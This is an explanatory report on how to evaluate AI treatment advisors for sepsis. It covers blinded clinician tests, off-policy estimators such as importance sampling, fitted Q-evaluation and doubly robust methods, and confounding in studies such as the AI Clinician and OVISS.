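Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania have proposed a different comparison, in which clinicians try to guess whether a treatment plan came from software or from people. The software, the AI Ventilator Assistant (AVA), is for ventilated patients with sepsis and acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury. According to the university's PAIR Center, the team trained it across seven health systems to recommend twelve ventilator settings at once.

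Angeli Gazola, Bishop and colleagues (2025) set out the protocol in *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*. They planned to recruit 350 critical care clinicians from six American hospitals and show each of them nine written cases based on real patients. Each case comes with a treatment plan that is equally likely to be AVA's or the one the patient's clinicians carried out. The main outcome is how accurately participants identify the plan's source. Secondary outcomes include their ratings of each plan's safety and appropriateness.

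The team will use an equivalence test, which is a sound choice because a small, imprecise study could seem to support the software in an ordinary test just by finding no significant difference from guessing. An equivalence test requires the whole confidence interval to fall within a narrow band around the result expected from guessing.

Syfrah's copy of the registry entry gives a start date of 5 December 2025 and a planned end of 1 May 2026. It lists eight cases per participant, four from each source, while the protocol lists nine. In the protocol, the team promised results in 2026, but it appears to have published none as of December.

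According to the protocol, if clinicians consistently cannot tell AVA's plans from real ones, this is "a strong preclinical signal of safety and appropriateness". The test is useful because it puts no patient at risk and could expose plans so odd that no clinician would write them. But passing it is weak evidence of safety, because accuracy at guessing the source is averaged over all the plans and can hide rare errors. Suppose 2% of the software's plans contain a gross error that every participant recognises as a machine's, and participants guess at random about all the others. They would identify 51% of the software's plans and 50% of the human ones, for an overall accuracy of 50.5%, which would pass an equivalence test with a band from 45% to 55%. The test may also include no such error. If all participants see the same nine cases, they judge only nine AVA plans, and there is an 83% chance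 that none of the nine contains one.

Human care is also an imperfect standard. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* (Streiffer, Press and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar blinded study that several of the same researchers completed in primary care. Their software learned to imitate clinicians' diagnoses and orders for tests and referrals. Ten clinicians reviewed lists of diagnoses and orders for 799 visits without knowing whether the lists came from the patient's own clinician or from one of two versions of the software. They counted the entries they disagreed with or found missing. For diagnoses, the main version had about 0.3 more disagreements per visit than the real clinicians, within the allowed margin of one. For orders, it had about 1.3 more, outside the margin.

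The margin of one was generous, since reviewers disagreed with a median of one of the real clinicians' diagnoses per visit. The median disagreement rate was 25%, so software could match the clinicians and reviewers would still disagree with a quarter of its diagnoses. Streiffer and colleagues warn that imitating clinicians can reproduce biased practice, such as under-recognizing some conditions in older adults. They treat the result as evidence that the software's diagnoses resemble real practice, not that they are correct.

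The premise is weaker still for a reinforcement-learning sepsis advisor, which is meant to improve on physicians' choices. The AI Clinician recommended vasopressors much more often than physicians gave them, so participants who noticed that pattern could recognize its advice whether or not it was safe. If a unit habitually gives too much fluid, an advisor that copied the habit would pass, while one that corrected it might fail.

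The safety ratings are therefore more informative than the guesses. A team adapting the design for a sepsis advisor could make those ratings the main outcome and add plans with doses known to be dangerous. If reviewers rate those plans as safe, their approval of the advisor's plans is weak evidence that the advisor's plans are safe.

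## Estimating how patients would have fared under the advisor

Off-policy evaluation is a way to use the outcomes of patients whom physicians treated without the advisor's input to estimate whether more patients would survive under the advisor, which comparing doses cannot show. It provides the only evidence about survival that a silent study can produce, and with a few hundred patients that evidence is usually very weak.

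### The missing outcomes

The woman in the first example survived after her physicians gave fluid alone at 08:00. Nobody observed how she would have fared on the combination the advisor recommended, so analysts have to infer it from similar patients who received that combination.

The estimate depends on four assumptions. Physicians must sometimes have chosen the recommended action in similar patients (overlap). The record must contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Physicians often have unrecorded reasons for their choices that violate this assumption, and no estimator can correct for them. Each state must describe the patient before the treatment, but with fixed time steps it can include measurements taken afterward. A recommended action must also refer to the same treatment as the matching recorded action. An estimate for a very broad dose level, such as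 the AI Clinician's top level for fluid, reflects whatever mix of volumes physicians gave.

Grouping patients into states can also discard information. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that merging patients who need different statistical weights can make a policy's value impossible to determine, however large the sample. Suppose one of the advisor's states contains equal numbers of mild and severe cases. Physicians give norepinephrine to 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones, and mortality on the drug is 10% for mild cases and 40% for severe ones. If everyone in the state received the drug, 25% would die. But 80% of the patients who actually received it were severe cases, so mortality among them is 34%, and an analyst who sees only the state cannot correct the figure. Analysts should therefore model physicians'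 choices from the full record, even if the advisor works with groups.

### Weighting patients by the care they received

Importance sampling gives more weight to patients whose treatment was likelier under the advisor's policy than under the physicians'. The weight of patient i is

wᵢ = Π [π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) / b(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)]

where sᵢₜ is the patient's state at decision point t and aᵢₜ is the action the physicians took. π(a | s) is the probability that the target policy takes action a in state s, b(a | s) is the same probability for the behaviour policy, and Π means that the ratios for all the patient's decision points are multiplied together. The estimated value of the target policy is

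IS = (1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ

where n is the number of patients, Gᵢ is patient i's return (the discounted sum of rewards) and Σ adds over patients.

An advisor that recommends exactly one dose has a π of 1 for that dose and 0 for all other doses. If the physician departs from the advice even once, the patient's weight is therefore zero, and the analysis discards all of her data.

Suppose physicians in the hypothetical study of 400 patients choose the recommended action with probability 0.8 at each of 18 decision points, independently each time. The chance that a patient's care matches the advice throughout is 0.8¹⁸, or about 1.8%, which amounts to about 7 patients. If two of the seven die, the estimated mortality under the advisor is 29%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 71%, so the advisor could be far better or far worse than the physicians.

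Each matching patient has a weight of 1/0.018, or about 55.5, and stands in for 55 others. By luck, ten patients might match instead of seven. If nine of them survive, importance sampling estimates survival at 9 × 55.5 / 400, which is 125%. Weighted importance sampling avoids such results by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

WIS = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here WIS gives 9/10, or 90%. But the estimate is somewhat biased in small samples, because it can only be an average of the outcomes of the patients who happened to match. If only one patient matches, the policy's estimated value is her outcome.

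Both versions get worse as the number of decisions grows. Jiang and Li (2015) note in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the variance of importance sampling can easily grow exponentially with the number of steps. With 36 decisions at the same probability, the expected number of matching patients would be 0.13.

### Effective sample size and overlap

When weights differ between patients, counting those with a non-zero weight overstates the information. The effective sample size corrects for this:

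ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Four patients with equal weights have an ESS of 4. If their weights are 9, 1, 1 and 1, the ESS is 12² / 84 ≈ 1.7, because one patient dominates the average. The seven matching patients above all have the same weight, so their ESS is 7.

Small effective sample sizes (ESS) are normal in medical data. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which studied learned drug policies for stroke in a registry of 129,000 patients, found an ESS of 0.21% of the sample. The study's threshold was about 10%, so the researchers ruled out importance sampling.

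A larger ESS can still be misleading. Suppose the average agreement in the 400-patient study is still 0.8, but half the patients are straightforward, with agreement of 0.95 at each decision, and half are difficult, with agreement of 0.65. We would then expect about 79 straightforward patients to match the advisor at every decision, but only 0.09 difficult patients, so there is about a 92% chance that no difficult patient matches throughout. The ESS has risen from 7 to about 79, but the estimate probably describes only the straightforward patients.

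An average weight far from 1 across the whole cohort is a warning sign. Here it would be about 0.5 because no weighted patient represents the difficult half. Analysts should also compare the weighted patients' age, SOFA score and length of stay with those of everyone else.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), who include several of the AI Clinician's developers, found this pattern in real sepsis records. Their *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* tested a similar advisor on the records of 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 patients had a non-zero weight, and their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy of always choosing the physicians' most common action matched every treatment decision for only 167 patients, so the problem is not limited to advisors that recommend unusual treatments.

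Under one weighted estimator, a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressor scored highest. Only patients who had needed neither counted toward its score, and they were at lower risk from the start. A team can use such absurd policies to test an estimator. If "never treat" scores as well as the advisor, the estimator cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones in that dataset.

Evaluators should check overlap before computing a value. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) defines a positivity violation as a strategy that calls for an action in a state where clinicians never took it, which makes the estimate unreliable for every patient who passes through that state. The number of patients affected matters more than the number of decisions. If physicians would almost never choose the recommended dose at 200 of the 7,200 decision points, and those points are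 spread over 120 patients, the problem affects only 3% of decisions, but weighting cannot represent 30% of the cohort.

### Estimating the physicians' probabilities

Analysts have to estimate b, the probability that physicians would choose each dose, from what physicians did in similar patients. Small errors in these estimates build up when analysts multiply the ratios.

Suppose the true probability is 0.8 at every step, but the model estimates 0.75 for sicker patients. The weight of each sicker patient who matches throughout is then too large by a factor of (0.8/0.75)¹⁸, or 3.2. If three of the seven matching patients are sicker and both deaths are among them, this error of five percentage points raises estimated mortality from 29% to 47%.

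Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, measured this effect in a simple navigation task with 15 steps. An average error of 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could make the estimate of the policy's value wrong by more than 50%. The probabilities need to be calibrated, meaning that physicians chose a dose in about 70% of the decisions where the model gave it a 70% chance. A model can be good at predicting the most likely dose and still be badly calibrated.

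When the same team compared models on sepsis records, a neural network was often overconfident, especially for the sickest patients. A nearest-neighbour method, which finds similar past patients and counts the treatments they received, seemed much better calibrated. However, the comparison was biased towards this method because the team also used nearest neighbours to define the right answer.

In a second, fairer test, they split the patients into two groups and treated the physicians' policy in one group as the target, so they could compare the estimate with observed outcomes. With random splits, the mean squared error of a weighted estimator was 2.48 with nearest neighbours and 4.04 with the neural network. A silent-study team can run the same test on its own hospital's older records.

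The data used to fit the model also matter. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating b from the same patients used in the evaluation often gave a smaller error than using the true probabilities. Suppose physicians choose a dose half the time on average, but by chance 60 of 100 patients received it. Those 60 patients would count as 120 if weighted by the true probability, but as 100, the correct number, if weighted by the observed 0.6. They also found that including earlier history can help. This makes sense in sepsis, because physicians are much more likely to give norepinephrine at noon to a patient who was already on it at 08:00.

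### Modelling outcomes instead of weighting them

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) uses every patient, including those whose physicians departed from the advice. It estimates Q(s, a), the expected return if staff take action a now and follow the advisor afterwards. The program starts with Q = 0 everywhere and works in rounds. In round k, it computes a target for every recorded decision:

y = r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Qₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

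Here r is the reward that followed the decision, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, a′ is any action available there and Qₖ₋₁ is the function from the previous round. The sum runs over all those actions. The program then fits a new function, Qₖ, that predicts the targets from the states and actions. After the last round, the estimated value of the policy is

FQE = (1/n) Σ V(sᵢ₁), with V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

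The first sum averages over the patients' starting states, and the second runs over the possible actions.

FQE can use the woman's 08:00 decision even though her treatment did not match the advisor's recommendation. Her physicians gave fluid alone, and no reward followed immediately. If the current function assigns a value of 60 to the advisor's noon recommendation, the target for fluid alone at 08:00 is 0.99 × 60, or 59.4. The program uses this target to improve its estimate for that treatment.

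FQE's weakness is that it returns a value even for doses that no similar patient received, and the result doesn't show that the value is extrapolated. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) traces one source of FQE's instability to differences between the states in the data and those the target policy would reach. Giving more weight to the states the policy would reach restored stability in small test problems, but this requires some data from those states.

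A simple calculation can show that a model's estimate is far too optimistic. Gottesman and colleagues calculated that, for their sepsis data, a value of about 50 on a scale from −100 to +100 would mean that nobody died. A model of how patients move between states, which is related to FQE, estimated the learned policy's value at about 70. That would require both zero mortality and much shorter stays.

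Taking the value from the function that the advisor learned during training is even worse. In the stroke study, this gave values 5 to 131 times as large as those from FQE. FQE showed a small improvement (p = 0.048), which the researchers later traced to confounding.

The *doubly robust* (DR) estimator starts with FQE and uses weights to correct it:

DR = FQE + (1/n) Σ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ wᵢₜ [rᵢₜ + γV(s′ᵢₜ) − Q(sᵢₜ, aᵢₜ)]

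The sums run over patients and decision points. Here wᵢₜ is the product of patient i's ratios up to decision t, rᵢₜ is the reward after that decision, and s′ᵢₜ is the next state. The expression in square brackets is the difference between what happened and what the model predicted.

Suppose that, for a single decision, the outcome model predicts that 80% of the 400 patients would survive under the advice. Physicians gave the recommended dose to 320 of them, each of whom has a weight of 1.25, and 75% of the 320 survived. The weighted correction is −5 percentage points, so the DR estimate is 75%. If the model had predicted 75%, the correction would be zero even with the wrong weights. The estimator is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it is right if either the outcome model or the physicians' probabilities are right.

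DR can also fail in both ways at once. With 18 decisions, the last corrections depend on the same seven patients. If the outcome model is also poor, a few heavily weighted errors can make the estimate very inaccurate. Jiang and Li point out that DR reduces only the variance that comes from the choice of actions, so it can remain imprecise when similar patients have very different outcomes.

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 methods on eight test problems, none of them medical, and found that no method was best overall. FQE did comparatively well when the two policies differed greatly and data were limited. Weighted methods suited short sequences and similar policies. When the behaviour policy was poorly estimated, both weighting and doubly robust methods did worse than simple outcome models. These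 results favour FQE as the main estimator for a silent study with 18 decisions per patient, with a weighted estimate reported beside it to show how little direct evidence there is.

Newer estimators may reduce the variance. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) tested one on two sepsis simulators, where researchers can compute a policy's true value. The estimator cut the typical error of weighted importance sampling from 0.291 to 0.057 in one simulator and from 0.053 to 0.027 in the other. But no estimator can supply outcomes for a treatment nobody received.

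### Sepsis evaluations in 2026

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative recent example because it reports its reliability checks in full. A language model proposes doses that resemble clinicians' choices, and a separate program picks the one with the highest estimated value. The team tested the system on the stored records of 500 patients, with a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death.

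| Policy | DR estimate | FQE estimate | ESS (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
| Language-model advisor | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |
| Program trained to copy clinicians | −0.481 | 0.583 | 2.46 |

The advisor scored higher than the clinicians on both estimators. The doubly robust estimate of the difference was 0.214, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.091 to 0.300. The effective sample size was only 1.9, and one patient accounted for two-thirds of the total weight, so this interval is not the clear evidence of benefit it would normally be. The team had also capped the importance ratios at 20, which affected 47% of decisions.

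The most damaging result is in the bottom row of the table, for a program trained to imitate the clinicians. It should score about the same as they do, and under FQE it does. The DR estimate is far below theirs, with an interval from −0.819 to 0.896. If DR is this inaccurate for an imitation of current practice, it can't be trusted to detect an improvement on that practice. DR also gave a policy of random doses a value of −1.50, although the worst possible return is −1.

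A calculation like the one Gottesman and colleagues used leads to the same conclusion. At the average length of stay in these data, a value of 0.881 corresponds to a hospital mortality of about 2%, compared with the actual 15.2%. Adjusting fluid and vasopressor doses is unlikely to prevent almost all deaths from sepsis.

The confidence interval can be this narrow because the team resampled patients but kept the fitted models fixed, which leaves out uncertainty about the models. Agreement between the two estimators is weaker evidence than it seems, since the doubly robust (DR) estimator is built on the predictions from fitted Q evaluation (FQE). Zhao recommends treating such agreement as a diagnostic that does not justify the assumptions the estimators share. Pei and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say that their estimated values are not treatment effects or changes in mortality.

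Other studies from the year report gains with less detail. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha, 2026) found that a learned policy beat clinicians on three estimators: 9.18 against 8.60 with WIS, 18.42 against 17.76 with FQE, and 17.80 against 17.50 with a weighted DR estimator. These gains are all below 0.7 points, but WIS and FQE differ by about nine points on the value of the clinicians' own policy, which can be calculated directly from the patients' outcomes. Unless the two use different scales, at least one is wrong by many times the reported gain.

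*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used weighted importance sampling on the records of 6,928 patients to compare an AI policy with clinicians, overall and in several kinds of complex case. The policy's reward combines survival with smaller amounts for changes in the SOFA score. Frequent rewards can help step-by-step versions of importance sampling, which weight each reward only by the decisions that came before it. But a policy can earn some of this reward just by giving less vasopressor, which lowers the SOFA score. The study calculated its confidence interval from 10,000 bootstrap samples. Drawing more samples makes the calculation more stable but doesn't increase the number of patients whose care matched the advice.

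The choice of reward and estimator can determine the result. *Position* (2024), a critique based on more than 17,000 evaluations with a public sepsis dataset, found that the apparent performance of learned policies varied greatly with the measure and with how researchers set up the problem. Random policies sometimes did better than learned ones.

### Narrower questions with better answers

A silent study can provide more evidence about following the advisor for a few hours than for three days, because a patient whose first few treatment decisions match the advice counts as a match for the shorter period even if her later care departs from it.

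| Advice followed for | Expected matching patients | Margin of error if mortality is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| First decision (4 hours) | 320 | ±5 points |
| First 3 decisions (12 hours) | 205 | ±6 points |
| First 6 decisions (24 hours) | 105 | ±9 points |
| All 18 decisions (72 hours) | 7 | About 4% to 71% (2 deaths among 7) |

The top row gives the estimated mortality if staff followed the advisor for four hours and then treated patients as usual. Because the advisor was trained to plan a whole course of treatment, this estimate will understate the benefit of an early dose that helps only if the right later doses follow.

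The comparison with current practice is more precise than the estimate of mortality under the advisor, because following the advice would change the first dose for only 80 of the 400 patients. The margin of error on the difference in overall mortality is about 2.2 points. But a 2-point gain across all 400 patients would require mortality among those 80 to be 10 points lower on the recommended dose than on the alternatives, a very large effect for one four-hour decision.

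The other option is to evaluate a policy closer to what physicians already do. If the advisor's dose replaced the physicians' choice at a random quarter of decision points, patients would receive the recommended dose 85% of the time instead of 80%. This mixed policy allows departures from the advice, so a patient whose treatment departs from it no longer gets a weight of zero. The expected effective sample size (ESS) over all 18 decisions is about 303 of the 400 patients. If the advisor's dose replaces half the choices, the expected ESS is about 134.

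This estimates how patients would fare if the advisor shifted care slightly toward its recommendations. That is closer to how staff would use the software, but physicians would not accept a random quarter of the advice. They would probably accept the advice they already agreed with, which would change care less. A smaller shift also has a smaller effect, so the study may not detect it even with a larger effective sample size.

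Pei and colleagues used a mixture like this for 571 patients at a second hospital. They chose the strength of the mixture so that, in patients set aside for checking, the ESS was at least 10% of the sample and at least 10 patients, and no patient had more than 10% of the total weight. The advisor's estimated advantage fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. The two results are not directly comparable, because the second hospital had different patients and its analysis covered only vasopressors. Still, the advantage was no longer clear in the analysis with adequate overlap.

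A silent-study protocol can adopt the same limits. In the 400-patient study, the team would report a value only if the effective sample size was at least 40 and no single patient accounted for more than a tenth of the total weight. Otherwise, it would report that the data were insufficient to estimate it.

### What live data add

Patients in a silent study receive current care, so an estimate based on them compares the advisor with the care it would replace. The live log also records when each result arrived and when the advisor made each recommendation.

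The log should hold the advisor's score or probability for every possible action, as well as its top recommendation. Gottesman and colleagues suggest evaluating policies that allow several reasonable actions, because more patients' actual treatment then matches the policy and counts toward the estimate. A team that stored only the recommended dose would have to rerun the software to evaluate such a policy.

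The team can also fix the reward, the estimator, the horizon and the limits on ESS before any outcome exists. This helps because three estimators, two rewards and four horizons make 24 possible analyses, and at least one may favour the advisor by chance.

Live data don't improve overlap, because physicians still choose the treatment without seeing the advice. They also don't show physicians' unrecorded reasons for treatment, and they come from far fewer patients than a stored database, so the estimate of the same policy's value is much less precise. A sensible compromise is to fit the outcome model on the hospital's older records and use the new patients to check and correct it. This also keeps the new data out of the model fitting, as Jiang and Li's version of the DR estimator requires.

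### Estimates made before the study ends

Some patients' outcomes are still unknown while a study is running, and deaths become known sooner than survival. If the hypothetical study enrolls five patients a week, it will have 200 after 40 weeks, about 135 of whom will have reached day 90. Suppose 40 of those 135 (30%) have died. Of the 65 more recent patients, 12 have died and the rest are alive but have not reached day 90. An analyst who uses every outcome known so far will count 52 deaths in 147 patients, or 35%.

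The simplest solution is to include only patients who enrolled at least 90 days before the analysis, whatever their outcome. Survival methods can also use the shorter follow-up of recent patients, because the date of the analysis does not depend on how ill they are.

Patients who cannot be traced after discharge are a different problem, because the chance of losing contact may depend on whether they are alive. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) shows that this kind of missing reward can bias both importance sampling and FQE. Its method estimates missing rewards from the state that follows, and it did well on simulated data and stored sepsis records. A hospital usually has no record of a patient's state after they leave, so national death records would be more useful for 90-day survival.

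Repeated analyses raise the chance of a false positive. If there is no true difference and a team tests for one five times at even intervals, using the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14%. Statistical methods can correct for this by setting a stricter threshold for each test. In the 400-patient study, these analyses would also have very little data. Of the 135 patients with complete follow-up at week 40, two or three would have treatment that matched the advice throughout, so one death could move estimated mortality from zero to a third or a half.

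The team should wait until every patient has reached day 90 before computing the value estimate. Interim analyses in an ordinary trial protect participants from a harmful treatment, but in a silent study the advice does not reach the patients, so waiting does not harm them.

A retrained advisor, like a repaired one, must be tested on new patients, because Jiang and Li's estimators stay unbiased only if the target policy does not depend on the evaluation data. If the team retrains the advisor on the first 200 patients, it must test the new version on the remaining 200, of whom three or four would receive treatment that matched its advice throughout. The old version would also be tested on only half the patients, unless the computer kept running it alongside the new one.

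Physicians' behaviour can also change during the study, for example when a new guideline recommends starting norepinephrine earlier. A single estimate of b for the whole study would then be wrong both before and after the change. If mortality also fell after the change for other reasons, such as better staffing, patients whose care matched an advisor that favours early norepinephrine would appear to do better because more of them were treated in that period. Analysts can add calendar time to the behaviour model and check the model's calibration separately before and after the change.

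## Unrecorded reasons for treatment and the link between agreement and survival

A hypothetical man in septic shock has a mean arterial pressure of 58 mmHg and a lactate of 4 mmol/L, and the advisor recommends 500 mL of fluid. His physician scans his heart with bedside ultrasound, sees that it is weak and already overfilled, and gives him no fluid. She is busy and doesn't chart the scan, so anyone who reads the record later will see a patient who seemed to need fluid and didn't get it.

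His weak heart made him less likely to receive fluid and more likely to die. A factor that affects both treatment and outcome distorts comparisons between treated and untreated patients, which epidemiologists call confounding. Analysts can adjust for a factor in the record, such as lactate, but not for a scan that nobody charted.

### How agreement can predict survival without causing it

Suppose 200 patients have the same recorded state as this man, and the advisor recommends fluid for all of them. Half have a weak heart that only the ultrasound shows. With or without fluid, 50% of those with a weak heart die, and 20% of the others die.

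| | Fluid given, as advised | No fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Weak heart | 10 patients, 5 deaths | 90 patients, 45 deaths |
| Normal heart | 90 patients, 18 deaths | 10 patients, 2 deaths |
| Total | 100 patients, 23 deaths | 100 patients, 47 deaths |

Mortality is 23% among patients treated as advised and 47% among the rest. An analyst without the scans would conclude that following the advice halves mortality, although fluid had no effect on any patient's survival.

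The advice could even be harmful and still look good. If fluid raises mortality from 50% to 60% in patients with a weak heart, 24% of those treated as advised die. But giving fluid to all 200 patients would lead to 80 deaths, compared with 71 under the physicians' care. Because the 200 patients look identical in the data, off-policy evaluation would estimate mortality under the advice at 24% instead of the true 40%.

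Confounding also affects what the advisor learns. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Most such patients received aggressive treatment and many died, so the policies favoured an option physicians had rarely or never tried.

### The dose-match curve and its critics

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) offered the link between agreement and survival as further validation. The study averaged the gap between the given and recommended doses over each patient's stay and plotted mortality against it. For both fluid and vasopressors, mortality was lowest where the gap was smallest and rose when patients received more or less than recommended. Patients received the recommended amount of fluid, within 10 mL an hour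 or 10%, about 36% of the time. When vasopressor doses differed from the recommendation, physicians had given less than advised in 75% of cases.

*Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) had already used this kind of plot, presenting low mortality at a gap of zero as a sign that its learned policy was valid.

Gottesman and colleagues tested the plot a few months before the AI Clinician appeared. They drew it for a learned policy, one that gave random doses and one that never treated anyone. All three produced similar U-shaped curves, which were indistinguishable for vasopressors.

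Sicker patients get more norepinephrine, which can explain the never-treat curve. Suppose that, for this reason alone, 10% of patients on no norepinephrine die, compared with 25% of those on 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and 50% of those on 0.5. The "never treat" policy always recommends a dose of zero, so the gaps between the given and recommended doses are 0, 0.1 and 0.5, and mortality is lowest where care matched the policy.

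A policy that never recommends the top dose level has nearly the same curve as the never-treat policy because of how researchers divide doses into levels. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so the typical dose in every level except the top one is close to zero on the scale of the plot. The AI Clinician's second-lowest fluid level, for example, was 1 to 50 mL per four hours, on a plot that ran from −1,200 to +1,200 mL. Gottesman and colleagues advised researchers to avoid such plots and ask expert clinicians to check the policy instead.

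Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, made further criticisms of the published paper. The dose-match curves did not account for earlier illnesses or how promptly patients received antibiotics. The curves also differed between datasets. Giving up to 1.2 litres less fluid than advised nearly doubled mortality in the Boston data but seemed to have no effect in the data from other hospitals. In most of the developers' 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the physicians' policy.

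Jeter's team then built their own version, using hourly data from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. In one example they presented, a patient's blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for hours while their version recommended no treatment.

### The developers' replies

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues answered that weighted importance sampling had favoured the no-drug policy by counting only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have gained in the same way, because it recommended vasopressors more often than physicians gave them. This explains the no-drug result, but it doesn't show that the patients who counted towards the AI Clinician's score were typical. In Gottesman's similar analysis, the patients whose care matched the learned policy had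 unusually short stays.

They objected, with reason, that Jeter's team had tested a different model on a much smaller and sicker group, and that one patient proves little. They also pointed out that the patient's physicians had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, and said that "external factors" probably explained this. That is a reasonable guess, but in making it they conceded that physicians act on reasons missing from the record, which is the main problem with the dose-match curve.

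The developers attributed the difference between the curves partly to the small size of the Boston test set (3,417 admissions) and partly to uncertainty about whether restricting fluid does harm. They also acknowledged a flaw their critics had not raised. The plot averaged signed differences over the whole stay, so a litre too much and a litre too little cancelled out.

A redrawn version of the plot uses the total absolute difference, which stops positive and negative differences from cancelling but does not remove the confounding. Sicker patients get larger doses, which leave more room for large differences, and the total also grows with each additional decision.

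In response to doubts about their model of how patients move between states, the developers simulated 2.5 million patients under the physicians' policy. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, and actual mortality was 22.5%. This is a good check of the arithmetic, but a model of the 200 patients above would also reproduce their actual mortality and still be wrong about what would happen if everyone got fluid. Both sides agreed that the AI Clinician was not ready for use with patients, and the developers repeated their call for prospective tests.

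Researchers still use agreement as evidence. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) compared two learned policies and found that patients had lower mortality when their doses of the sedative propofol resembled one policy's, and higher mortality when the doses resembled the other's. The researchers also made the useful check of whether agreement varied with a score of patients' other illnesses, but such a score doesn't measure how ill a patient is that day.

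### OVISS

The OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), made a more serious attempt to deal with confounding. It used the records of 14,453 patients from 232 American hospitals. All the patients were already on norepinephrine, and the learned rule was for deciding each hour whether to add vasopressin, a second drug that narrows blood vessels. The team trained the rule on 3,608 patients from California hospitals, set aside 628 from the same hospitals and tested it on 10,217 from elsewhere.

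| In the 10,217 external patients | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from onset of shock to start | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median lactate at start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Clinicians gave vasopressin at some point to 2,362 of the patients for whom the rule advised it, but started it in the advised hour in only 338 (14%). These patients are about 4% of all those for whom the rule advised the drug, so the evidence on its main recommendation, to start vasopressin early in most patients, comes from a small minority.

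Using weighted importance sampling, the team estimated that the rule scored 31 points higher than the clinicians (95% confidence interval 15 to 52), but in the 628 California patients the estimated difference was 15 (−48 to 129). The points are hard to interpret because the reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, lactate, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal on an intensive-care review site, each hour of survival added 1 point and death subtracted 20. From these two components alone, a patient who left intensive care after 24 hours would get the same total as one who died there after 44.

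The main analysis compared hours in which clinicians' actions matched the rule with hours in which they didn't. The researchers weighted the data to balance recorded factors such as illness severity, and found an odds ratio for death of 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) in favour of matching. This is much better than plotting raw mortality against agreement, but weighting can't balance unrecorded factors. The Bottom Line notes that the data lacked heart ultrasound findings, response to fluid and capillary refill (a quick bedside test of blood flow to the skin).

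Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that early vasopressin may reflect greater vigilance and closer monitoring, and they list this among the ways the rule might improve outcomes. But if vigilant teams both start vasopressin earlier and save more patients, survival could be higher with early vasopressin even if the drug itself doesn't help. The odds ratio for needing kidney replacement therapy was 0.47, which is surprisingly low given that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found little improvement in kidney function. Those trials did not test individually timed treatment, so they don't rule out a benefit from it, but confounding is at least as plausible an explanation.

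### What an E-value of 1.46 means

An E-value shows how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result away. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

*Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives two adjustments that OVISS needs. When the outcome is common (15% or more), the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio, and a ratio below 1 has to be inverted. Hospital mortality in the external datasets was 28% to 43%, so the calculation is:

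1. √0.81 = 0.90
2. 1 / 0.90 = 1.11
3. 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46

This matches the published E-value of 1.46. A factor could explain the whole result if, beyond everything the team had adjusted for, it were 1.46 times as common in care that departed from the rule and multiplied the risk of death by 1.46.

The two numbers need not be equal. If a factor is *a* times as common in one group and multiplies the risk of death by *b*, it can distort the risk ratio by at most

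a × b / (a + b − 1)

If both are 1.46, this is 1.11, as required. A factor that raised the risk 2.5 times, as the weak heart did in the first example, would need to be only 1.2 times as common, since 1.2 × 2.5 / 2.7 is also 1.11.

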